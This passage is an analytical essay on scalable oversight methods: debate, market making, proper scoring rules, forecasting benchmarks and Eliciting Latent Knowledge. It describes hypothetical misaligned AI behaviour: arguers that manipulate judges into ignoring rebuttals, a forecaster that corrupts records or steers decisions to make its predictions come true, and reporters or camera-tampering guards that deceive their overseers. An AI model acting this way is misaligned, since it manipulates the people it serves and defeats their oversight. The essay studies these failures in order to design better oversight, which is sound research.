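| All the steps rest on one definition, and stand or fall together | 0.999 |

If each of an argument's 1,000 steps has a 0.001 chance of being flawed, the probability that the whole argument is sound can be anywhere from 0 to 0.999. It can't exceed 0.999 because the whole argument can't be more likely to be sound than any one of its steps. It can be as low as 0 because the chance of at least one flaw can be as high as the sum of the separate chances, which is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

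The judge might instead add up the forecaster's doubts about each step. These total one expected flaw for the false claim, and would total zero if the forecaster were certain an argument was honest and gave every step a probability of 1. This separates the two cases only if the forecaster's probabilities are accurate to well within a thousandth. If it gives each step of an honest argument 99.9%, simply because it sometimes makes mistakes, the total is the same as for the false claim. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect even 99% confidence from judges on the final subclaims of their physics arguments.

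Barnes and Christiano had also encountered the problem of related flaws in debate. Suppose a dishonest debater asserts A and B, and the honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, these figures leave out the fact that A and B can't both be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters give a probability for each claim assuming the earlier claims are true. The honest debater then gives A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of zero if A is true. Multiplying the two gives zero, the correct probability that both are true.

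The same method gives the right answer for the 1,000 steps. The forecaster gives the first step a 0.999 probability of being sound. For each later step, it estimates the probability that the step is sound if all the earlier ones are, which is 0.998 for step 501, 0.9 for step 991, and 0 for the last step. The product of all 1,000 probabilities is zero, and the forecaster hasn't had to identify the flawed step.

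These answers are hard to score. To test the forecast for the last step, the judge needs a case in which the other 999 steps are sound, and confirming this takes 999 checks. If the judge instead assumes they are sound and checks only the last step, it will find that step sound 999 times in 1,000, and the forecaster will learn to answer 0.999 again.

### Asking about the whole argument

The judge could instead ask only whether the whole argument is sound. This resembles Hubinger's suggestion that the arguer quote the forecaster's verdict on an argument, and the answer is again a forecast of the judge's final belief. For the false argument, the forecaster would give 0.99 with the trusting judge, 0.5 with the dismissive one and 0.4975 with the calibrated one, so the judge would learn almost nothing new.

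A judge who defers to the forecaster could learn more from its forecasts. Suppose the judge adopts whatever probability *p* the arguer quotes, unless the ten checks expose a flaw. If the claim is false, the checks have a 1% chance of finding the flaw, so the accurate forecast is 0.99*p*. The forecaster lowers its answer to match, the arguer quotes the lower figure, and over many rounds of training the forecast falls to zero. If the claim is true, the checks never lower the forecast, so the judge can clearly tell the two cases apart.

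The same process also magnifies the judge's errors. If a well-written argument leads the judge to add one percentage point to the quoted figure, the forecast for the false claim settles where *p* = 0.99(*p* + 0.01), which gives *p* = 0.99, the trusting judge's figure. If the judge habitually subtracts a point, the forecasts for true claims fall to zero, as do those for false ones. Deference therefore works only with a judge whose biases are much smaller than one percentage point.

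### False arguments that stay convincing

Real judges are not calibrated, and they may still believe a false argument after hearing every possible counterargument. Hubinger raised this concern in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. Even if training succeeded completely and the model reported exactly what the judge would believe once the exchange had settled, he was not sure that the answer would be good, because some bad arguments might convince people more than any good argument does. A better forecaster would not help, because the error is in the belief it predicts.

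One commenter on Hubinger's post gave the example of a list of 100 numbers that add up to about 1,000. The arguer says that it picked two at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be around 2,500, when in fact it chose two of the largest. If this shifts the judge's answer even slightly, the arguer has a reason to say it. Hubinger replied that a temporary effect does no harm, because if a later message can undo it, the forecaster learns that the judge's final belief won't change and the arguer stops gaining from the trick. He thought that such messages probably exist, and that cross-examination might also catch the lie. The commenter answered that all of this has to fit within the length of the exchange. Cross-examination also works better against the false sample than against an obfuscated argument, since the arguer knows how it chose 20 and 30.

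A commenter on the post by Barnes and Christiano described a more familiar kind of unpersuadable judge. The commenter argued that wrong beliefs tend to come in sets, and that people use some beliefs in a set to explain away the contradictions caused by the rest. Two people with different worldviews therefore won't agree on which steps are valid, and comparing their arguments step by step won't resolve their disagreement.

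The evidence on whether models argue better for what they believe is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. But in direct comparisons, arguments against the models' beliefs scored higher on quality, particularly clarity and relevance. Even the debaters had no access to correct answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether true arguments win. In 2025, Gho and colleagues still listed protecting the forecaster from false claims as a practical challenge for market making.

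### A process that may not settle

Training might also fail to reach the truth because the forecasts never settle. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* noted that no fixed forecast can last if the arguer has a message that would move the judge away from any answer, including the right one. The commenter suspected that the only stable outcome might be a random mixture of strategies, which would give the true answer only some of the time.

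Suppose a judge sides with whichever argument came last, ending at 0.9 after a case for "yes" and at 0.1 after a case for "no". Whatever the forecaster predicts before the last message, the arguer sends the case that makes the prediction more wrong. The forecaster's safest prediction is therefore 0.5, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found a significant bias toward the second debater when the debaters spoke in turn, so order can affect model judges too.

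In the most detailed example in the comments on Hubinger's post, the judge has to say how many of a large number of flipped coins came up heads. The two models can see all the coins, but the judge sees only one per message. The judge estimates the total by adding half the number of unseen coins to the heads seen so far, which is sensible if the arguer picks coins at random.

With invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and the exchange allows ten messages. The judge starts at 500. Ten random coins include 5.2 heads on average, so the judge ends near 5.2 + 990/2 = 500.2. The accurate forecast is therefore 500.2, even though the forecaster can see that the answer is 520. Each coin moves the judge's estimate up or down by 0.5 and moves the forecast by about as much. The arguer therefore earns about 0.5 per message while the judge gets barely closer to the truth. The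 commenter accepted that a cleverer strategy for the judge would solve this problem, but doubted that judges could find one for every question.

The commenter suspected that the process might fail even if there were time to show every coin. If the arguer always shows them all, the forecaster learns to predict 520 from the start and never changes its forecast, so the arguer earns nothing. If the arguer instead sometimes shows a random coin and sometimes says nothing, the forecaster can't predict how many coins the judge will end up seeing, so each new coin changes its forecast and earns the arguer a reward.

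Hubinger replied that such an arguer is not myopic in the sense that *AI safety via market making* requires. A myopic arguer takes the forecaster as it is and chooses the best message for the current step. The arguer in the example benefits from withholding coins only because its habit of doing so has already shaped the forecaster. Hubinger compared this to the difference between causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, and some rival theories, which also consider how others would have predicted the act.

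This removes the arguer's reason for withholding coins, but doesn't give it a reason to show them. If the forecaster predicts 520 and never moves, a myopic arguer earns nothing whatever it does, so it may stop showing coins. The judge then stays at 500, and the forecaster drifts toward 500 too. Showing coins then earns a reward again, and the cycle can start over. Hubinger's proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* also has an arguer that earns nothing once the forecaster is right, and it rules out wrong forecasts on the grounds that they could be corrected. But one message is enough to correct the forecaster in that proof, whereas the judge of the coins needs a thousand.

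The commenter's broader complaint was that the arguer in Hubinger's scheme isn't solving a well-defined problem. Training rewards it for each step separately, but its messages change the situation it faces at the next step, so the standard theories of planning and of two-player games don't apply. The commenter guessed that the forecaster would not learn to report the truth about the coins even with unlimited data and model capacity. Because debate is zero-sum, the commenter thought it could be proved that debaters training against themselves reach the game's equilibrium, though such a proof would not rule out obfuscated arguments. Hubinger thought reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each step would be a good start, since it at least doesn't encourage planning ahead, but he offered no guarantee that it would produce the arguer he wanted.

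### The judge who stops reading

A forecast in market making may stop moving because the judge has stopped listening, but the method treats a stable forecast as a sign that the judge has heard everything relevant. Ofer, a commenter on *AI safety via market making*, imagined a first message that pushes the judge's belief as far as possible from the opening forecast and induces the judge not to look at anything that follows. All later forecasts then equal the judge's final belief, and the arguer gets the lowest possible loss on its first step. In another commenter's version, the arguer simply tells the judge to run out of the room.

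Once the forecaster learns what such a message does, it will predict the resulting belief from the start, so the arguer gains nothing by sending the message. The forecast is then stable and accurate about the judge's belief, but it has no connection to the truth. If the arguer has another such message for the opposite answer, the judge will believe whichever one it reads first, and the forecaster's safest prediction is again 0.5.

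Ofer added that debate seems to have the same problem. Rebuttals and cross-examination can't fix it, because they only work if the judge reads them. A developer could require judges to read every message but could not make them give weight to any of them. The arguer may not need extraordinary power over the judge. A long argument might persuade the judge to disregard anyone who says the argument is wrong but cannot name the faulty step. This is the trusting judge's rule, and it excludes the only objection available against an obfuscated argument.

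### What would make a judge persuadable

The calibrated judge learns so little because a reply has only a 1% chance of exposing a flaw. If the judge knew that replies to arguments of this type expose an existing flaw 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search would be strong evidence that the argument was honest. The forecasts would then be about 0.91 for a true claim and 0.09 for a false one.

Barnes and Christiano explain why this knowledge is often unavailable. Such flaws may be hard to find, or the honest side may not know whether they are. It may also know that they are easy to find, but only through an intuition formed by many examples, which it cannot convey to the judge. They note that even in mathematics, people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

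Barnes and Christiano considered two signs by which a judge might recognise obfuscated arguments from their form, but honest arguments can show both. The first is a mismatch between the argument and the reasoning that led the debater to its view. An honest debater's argument may have this mismatch too, because the debater has to replace its shortcuts and intuitions with steps that the judge can follow. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and conjunctive, as are many honest ones.

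A reader suggested debating directly whether an argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that suspicion would often rest on a feel for which approaches get messy, which is hard to defend in a debate. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in its arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different sign, which is that the conclusion depends on many human judgments being exactly right. They argue that people should distrust such arguments because human judgments are imprecise. A judge who follows this advice still can't tell which of the rejected arguments are false, and a true claim will lose if every argument for it needs that much precision.

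A record of the forecaster's accuracy could persuade the judge without any argument. If the forecaster had been right 95% of the time when it classified claims with 1,000-step arguments as true or false, the judge could move from 0.5 to 0.95 or 0.05 based on the classification alone. A record of how often past arguments were honest would help much less. If the judge learns that 95% of past 1,000-step arguments were honest, the judge's belief in a surviving argument rises to about 0.95, but the forecasts for true and false claims still differ by only about 0.01.

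A record of predicting judges correctly would not justify this trust, because a forecaster can perfectly predict a judge who has been misled. The record has to come from claims whose truth somebody established without relying on the judge's opinion, and the same accuracy has to carry over to claims nobody can check.

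## The case for scoring forecasts against later outcomes

Outcome-deferred resolution means waiting for the real-world answer and scoring the forecast against it. The judge's opinion doesn't affect the score, so a model gains nothing by persuading anyone. A forecaster can still use an argument as evidence, but the argument's length and polish don't directly affect the score, and a correct hunch scores as well as a proof of the same conclusion.

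### A hunch against an argument

Suppose a company is about to move its records to a new database and asks two forecasters whether the move will corrupt any of them. The first has seen thousands of such moves and says 0.9, but can't explain why. The second says 0.05 and presents a 1,000-step argument that the new design cannot corrupt anything. One step is wrong, and nobody can find it. Suppose also that the hunch is accurate, so that 90% of moves like this one do corrupt records. Brier's squared penalty then gives these results:

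| Forecaster | Report | Penalty if records are corrupted | Penalty if they are not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained hunch | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Persuasive false argument | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |

The outcome favours the first forecaster nine times in ten, even though nobody has found the faulty step and a trusting judge would have sided with the second forecaster. Luck can reverse the result on a single question, but over twenty independent questions like this one, the second forecaster would need at least eleven lucky outcomes to finish ahead. The chance of that is less than one in a million.

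The scoring also removes the reward for arguing dishonestly. If the second forecaster privately agrees that corruption is 90% likely, it might still win a debate with its argument. Under this scoring, submitting a forecast that matches the argument raises its expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.8125, so it does better to report 0.9. This assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. A model with access to the database could corrupt the records itself to make its forecast come true.

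### Paying for improvements

When several forecasters answer in turn, the sponsor may want to pay each one only for what it adds. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to do this in 2003, the market scoring rule, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe as an extension of proper scoring rules to prediction markets. If the previous forecast was *r*, the new one is *p*, and the outcome *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the squared-penalty version pays

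payment = (*r* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

A forecaster who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, and one who makes it worse owes money. Suppose the database market opens at 0.5, the forecaster with the false argument lowers it to 0.05, the one with the hunch then raises it to 0.9, and the database move does corrupt some records. The forecaster with the false argument receives 0.25 − 0.9025, a loss of 0.6525. The one with the hunch receives 0.9025 − 0.01, or 0.8925. The sponsor pays 0.24 in total, the opening forecast's penalty minus the final one's. The sponsor of a market that opens at 0.5 never pays more than 0.25, however many forecasters take part.

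The new forecaster can't change *r*, so it maximizes its expected payment by reporting what it believes, which minimizes its own expected penalty. A forecaster who reports several times might gain by first misleading the others and then correcting the price. Srinivasan and colleagues note that honest reporting is guaranteed in standard prediction markets when participants' private evidence is independent given the outcome.

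Unlike market making, Hanson's rule pays people only for moving the forecast toward the outcome. When a persuasive falsehood moves the forecast away from the outcome, whoever corrects the forecast earns more and doesn't have to say what was wrong with the argument.

### Checking a random sample

Some answers can be obtained but are expensive. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a scoring rule remains proper when only a constant fraction of forecasts are ever scored. For example, a journal could ask experts whether each of ten studies would replicate, then repeat only one, chosen at random.

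If the chance of a check is *c*, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *c*[*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²]. The factor *c* shrinks the penalty without changing which report is best. With a 1% chance of a check and a belief of 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.0016 for reporting 0.8 and 0.0020 for reporting 1. Multiplying every penalty by 100 brings the expected penalties back to what they would be if a check were certain, but makes the results depend more on luck.

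Checking answers at random works much better than checking steps at random, which usually misses a single flaw in a long argument. An overseer who fully settles ten randomly chosen questions out of 1,000 gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly on all of them. Training is harder than this suggests, because the model receives feedback on only ten questions and has to generalise from those to the other 990.

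Developers can check every forecast when the answers are easy to obtain. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes training a language model to predict which of eight ranges a piece of graphics-processor code's speedup over a reference version will fall into. The developers then run the code and compare the measured speedup with the prediction.

Honesty stops being the best policy if the chance of a check depends on the answer. Suppose a check happens with probability *a* when the answer is "yes" and *b* when it is "no". The report with the lowest expected penalty is then

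*p* = *aq* / (*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*))

This equals *q* for every belief only if *a* and *b* are equal. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether a program contains a security flaw. If it does, there might be a 50% chance that an attack eventually reveals it, but if it doesn't, there might be only a 5% chance that anyone does the work to prove it. A forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of a flaw should then report about 53%. Lehmann gives an extreme case, in which a firm asks for the probability that it will go bankrupt but can pay the forecaster only if it survives, so the forecaster's best report is zero whatever the risk.

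Forecasters may also misreport their beliefs if the forecast determines whether it gets checked. If an overseer investigates only forecasts above 0.5, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 can avoid any penalty by reporting 0.5. Forecasts that guide decisions have a similar problem, because people only observe what follows from the action they choose. Srinivasan and colleagues note that prediction markets used to guide decisions need every action to have some chance of being chosen. They add that even then, the forecasts may not measure an action's effect. If governments adopt a health policy only when mortality is already high, a market may correctly predict higher mortality under the policy even though the policy saves lives.

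### Scored probabilities in the 2020 debate rules

Barnes and Christiano scored debaters' probabilities with a rule based on KL distance, which they described informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over another. If the dishonest debater states 99.99% for a claim that is 98% likely to be true, then under a logarithmic score they gain ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true and lose ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. On average, the exaggeration lowers their score by about 0.086.

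Scoring the debaters' probabilities rewards honesty on the claim being scored, but the rules decided a debate by its final round, which concerned a small subclaim that the judge could assess. In the 1,000-step argument with one flaw, both debaters can honestly give a randomly chosen step a probability of 99.9% and score equally, even though only one of them is defending a false conclusion. If the dishonest debater says 99.99% instead, the honest one scores only about 0.0014 higher on average.

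Scoring the probability each debater gives the conclusion would immediately separate the honest debater, whose probability is near 0, from the dishonest one, whose probability is near 1. Barnes and Christiano couldn't rely on this, because the overseer in a debate has no answer to score against. They concluded that an overseer would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or grounds for trusting what models learn from data.

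### AI forecasts of live questions

Outcome scoring is useful only if models' beliefs are reasonably accurate. By 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

The main comparison is ForecastBench, in which language models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from databases of economic figures, conflicts and other records. The models are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models, a gap equal to roughly a year of progress, and extrapolated parity for November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's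 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. But the human forecasts dated from 2024 and covered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

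Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each question from a prediction platform, and this accounts for much of their accuracy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they had seen and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though the two that came closest, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, each beat it when tested alone. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

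The forecasting platform Metaculus compares humans and AI systems on the same live questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

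| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public, for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months.

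Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, may be harder for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes a test about a year earlier in which models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. These contests show that models have accurate beliefs about many events. But none included an opponent who planted obfuscated arguments in the evidence, so they do not show how well those beliefs would remain accurate if someone deliberately tried to mislead the models.

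### Training on resolved questions

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent training experiment. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. All the forecast dates were after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. The model forecast each event on several dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. On each date, it could search an archive of only the news published by then, read articles and run calculations before stating its probabilities. The reward was the negative Brier score against the eventual outcome, with a small penalty for badly formatted output.

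Ye and colleagues then tested the model on 230 other events from March to May 2026. Many had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for all outcomes and can reach 2.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Most likely outcome correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
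| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without this training | 0.624 | 50.0% |

On a second benchmark, the multi-date training reduced the score from 0.612 to 0.528. The trained model still did worse than the human crowd on the main test.

To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Various models' scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when they were given articles found by the trained model instead of the original. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. Training on outcomes can improve this kind of judgment without anyone grading the model's explanations.

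Smaller models have benefited too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) automatically generated questions from news reports and used them to train OpenForecaster8B. The model matched much larger proprietary models on events from May to August 2025, and its improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, carried over to other popular benchmarks. When Ye and colleagues applied this method to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved on one of their benchmarks but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They suspect this was because the method trains a model on articles already chosen for it and doesn't train it to search for its own.

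Rewarding models only for correct answers can make them overconfident, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind harmed calibration, while adding a reward for calibrated confidence improved calibration and kept accuracy high.

A proper scoring rule can still fail if the training algorithm changes its effect. Ye and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each attempt's advantage (its score minus the average) by the spread of the group's scores. This spread can depend on which outcome occurred, so dividing by it can give some outcomes more weight than others, as selective checking does. If the spread is twice as large when the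 answer is "no", a model whose estimate for "yes" is 0.7 learns to report about 0.82. In their experiments, the division hardly changed how often the top choice was correct, but it made forecasts too extreme and worsened their Brier scores, so they left it out.

Developers may also want to use a trained forecaster's predictions as rewards for another model, so that they don't have to check every result. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tests this with AI research proposals, rewarding them according to predictions of how the experiments would turn out. It reports that without fresh results from real experiments, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 0.72 to 0.37, worse than chance. With periodic updates from real runs, accuracy was still 0.61. Random checks would therefore have to continue throughout training, because an initially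 accurate forecaster may become less accurate as the other model learns to produce different proposals.

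## The objection that many questions never resolve

A question is unresolvable if there will never be an outcome or a practical check that can be used to score the forecast. A scoring rule then gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one answer to another. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that people often have to act on such questions anyway. Their examples are the effects of a policy, economic and political events in the distant future, and whether a social media post is misinformation. Overseers of AI systems face similar questions, and how much they can do about one depends on why it doesn't resolve.

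### Outcomes that nobody sees or that come too late

Suppose a company restricts what its AI agents may do, has no serious accident that year, and wants to know whether the restriction prevented one. Nobody can observe the same year without the restriction. The company could restrict a random half of its agents and compare accident rates. That would resolve a forecast about the average effect, but not one about whether the restriction prevented a particular accident.

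Other outcomes arrive too late to train on. An overseer might ask whether a system that manages a power grid will still act as its operators intend in thirty years. A proper scoring rule works as well over thirty years as over a week, but a developer training the forecaster now can only score shorter forecasts, and has to hope that accuracy over the first month is evidence of accuracy over the rest.

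Some outcomes are observed only when a disaster happens. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. In every year without a catastrophe, the second forecaster gets the smaller penalty. The chance of fifty such years in a row is about 61%, so the forecaster who understates the risk tenfold will probably still have the better record at the end of them. If the catastrophe also ends the scoring, as in Lehmann's example of the bankrupt firm, a forecaster scores best by reporting zero, whatever the risk.

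### Actions that nobody takes

Overseers often want a forecast before they choose. A company may ask whether a new system would leak customer data if released, and then not release it, so the question never resolves. Decision markets have this problem by design, because they run a separate market on each possible action, use the prices to choose one, and cancel the bets on the others.

This can reward a forecaster for steering the choice toward the option that is easiest to predict. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success, plan B is certain to fail, and the company picks the plan with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, the company picks A and the forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0% for A and 1% for B, the company picks B, which fails, and the penalty is 0.0001.

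A forecast can also mislead when information comes out before the decision. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 60% chance of being safe. An audit will establish whether it is, and the company will release the system only if it passes. Every system the company releases will then be safe, so a forecaster scored only on released systems should report 100%. That is a correct forecast of what will happen if the company releases the system, but an executive who skipped the audit because of it would run a 40% risk of releasing an unsafe system.

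The usual remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide each penalty by that chance. In the example of the two plans, the forecaster's expected penalty for each forecast is then the same as if the company were sure to try that plan. The total expected penalty is 0.25 for honest reporting and about 0.5 for the false reports. However, the company must sometimes take actions it would otherwise reject because of the forecasts. If each of 1,000 rejected releases has a 1% chance of going ahead anyway, about ten will. A company can accept that when testing web pages, but not when the forecast is that a system will escape its control.

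### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Suppose a model forecasts that a safety project will succeed with probability *p*, and funders read the forecast before deciding how much to give. The actual probability of success might then be, say, 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of success | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
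| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces, and it has the highest expected penalty. A forecaster that takes its own influence into account does best by declaring the project certain to fail or certain to succeed. Those two forecasts have the same expected penalty, although the funders would surely prefer one to the other.

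A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If a forecast of failure leads engineers to repair a machine, the machine keeps running and the scoring penalizes the forecaster for a useful warning. The question could instead ask whether the machine would fail without repairs, but it would then depend on leaving the machine unrepaired, which nobody does.

Developers can keep the forecast secret until the question resolves, but then nobody can use it. They can also show most forecasts and score only a random few that nobody reads, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the outcome. A counterfactual oracle is a forecaster that answers as if nobody would read its answer, and Hubinger wanted the forecaster in market making to behave like one. But whenever a forecast is scored, the overseer has to act without it, even if it predicts a disaster.

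### Checks too large to run

Sometimes a question has an answer that no forecast can change, but finding it would take too much work. For example, an overseer might want to know whether a program of ten million lines contains a back door that opens on only one input. Checking a random sample of questions gives forecasters a reason to be honest if the overseer can fully settle each question in the sample. If every question of this type takes too much work to settle, the chance of a check is zero, so the expected penalty gives forecasters no incentive to be honest.

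The overseer could check part of the answer instead. Take the earlier argument of 1,000 steps, which has exactly one flawed step if its conclusion is false, and suppose the overseer can afford to check ten steps. There are two obvious ways to turn this into a resolution:

- The overseer records "sound" unless the ten checks find a flaw. This is the trusting judge's rule, so the best forecast for a false argument is again 0.99.
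- The overseer scores a forecast only if the checks find a flaw. Every argument that receives a score is then unsound, so the best forecast is zero for honest arguments too.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem again. The forecaster may be able to predict correctly that the conclusion is false without finding the flaw, but neither rule rewards it for doing so, because the overseer would need to find the flaw to learn that the prediction was right.

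Developers can avoid this problem by constructing questions whose answers they already know. Someone who multiplies two secret primes knows the product's factors, and can therefore score forecasts about arguments that deny those factors exist. Similarly, someone who plants an error in a sound proof knows that the altered proof is wrong. But a planted error may be easier to recognise than one in an argument built to hide it, so success on these questions would count as evidence only if the skill carried over to such arguments.

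### Waiting for the judge to settle

In market making, the forecaster predicts the view the judge will hold once further arguments stop changing it. On a hard question, that may take longer than anyone can wait. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* asked what the forecaster would do with a question that takes people far longer to settle than anything in its training, and compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. The commenter wrote that people have argued about it for centuries and are still confused, for example about whether it is rational to vote and what keeps bad ideas from spreading wildly where speech is free.

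If training ends every exchange after a fixed number of messages, the forecaster learns to predict the judge's view at that point. The commenter thought this view might be essentially random, since it would depend on the judge's background and psychology. A fixed cutoff would do less harm if judges stayed uncertain until they had heard enough, but most people find that hard. The commenter suggested continuing until the judge's view settles and discarding any question that takes too long. Hubinger replied that he had always meant training to continue until the forecasts settled. But he couldn't say how the forecaster would handle a question that takes longer to settle after training, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows.

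Suppose every training question settles within 50 messages. One forecaster predicts the judge's settled view, and another predicts the judge's view after 100 messages. They make the same forecasts throughout training and receive the same penalties. On a question like the one from 1690, the judge's estimate might be 0.2 after 100 messages and 0.9 after 10,000, so the two forecasters would disagree sharply.

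Hubinger called the second forecaster a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the model is not optimizing the loss that training was supposed to instil, though he thought the distinction was murky. He guessed that a model really trying to report the judge's eventual view would not use a fixed cutoff but might average over exponentially distributed stopping times. If the stopping times averaged 100 messages and the judge changed their mind only after several thousand, the forecast would still be about 0.2. He was more pessimistic about simply scaling up the methods of the time, which he expected would produce a model that tried to trick its users.

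The commenter worried about urgent decisions, such as whether to support an AI-based system of government or how to answer a hostile superintelligence that demands most of humanity's resources. Hubinger preferred to avoid irreversible decisions while people are still working things out, but conceded that this might not be possible.

### Training on the questions that do resolve

The main answer to all these cases is to train a forecaster on questions that resolve and rely on its skill and honesty carrying over to questions that don't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse a strategy of this kind using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would look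 good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The model could not predict the resulting video unless its calculations somehow reflected the tampering.

Developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly when the actions are too complicated for people to follow.

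Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which description fits. The *human simulator* ignores the predictor's information about the diamond and reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

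People judge the training cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Changing the scoring rule cannot help, because every scoring rule only compares the answer with the label. If people sometimes made mistakes, the score would favour the simulator. For example, if 5 labels in 1,000 were wrong and both reporters always answered with certainty, the translator's total Brier penalty would be 5 and the simulator's would be 0.

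Scoring against real outcomes reduces this problem, because a forecaster that only repeats what experts expect will score badly whenever events surprise the experts. But somebody has to record the outcome, and a forecaster can learn to predict what gets recorded rather than what happened. In the example of the company that moves its records to a new database, suppose one forecaster predicts whether the move will corrupt any records, and another predicts whether the company's tests will report corruption. As long as the tests catch all corruption, the two forecasters get the same score. If the move causes corruption that no test can detect, the first might give a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability close to 0.

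Better tests would narrow the gap, just as more cameras would in the vault. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all. They also think it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge doesn't claim that training would produce the human simulator. It says an honest reporter is plausible at first sight, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But it seeks a training method that works even in the worst case, so a single plausible counterexample is enough reason to look for a better method.

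One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever situations look the same on camera, while the translator's answers differ. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a simulator could get this reward without translating. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one possible world that fits the video, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary but are no more truthful. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is too.

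### Learning the prior

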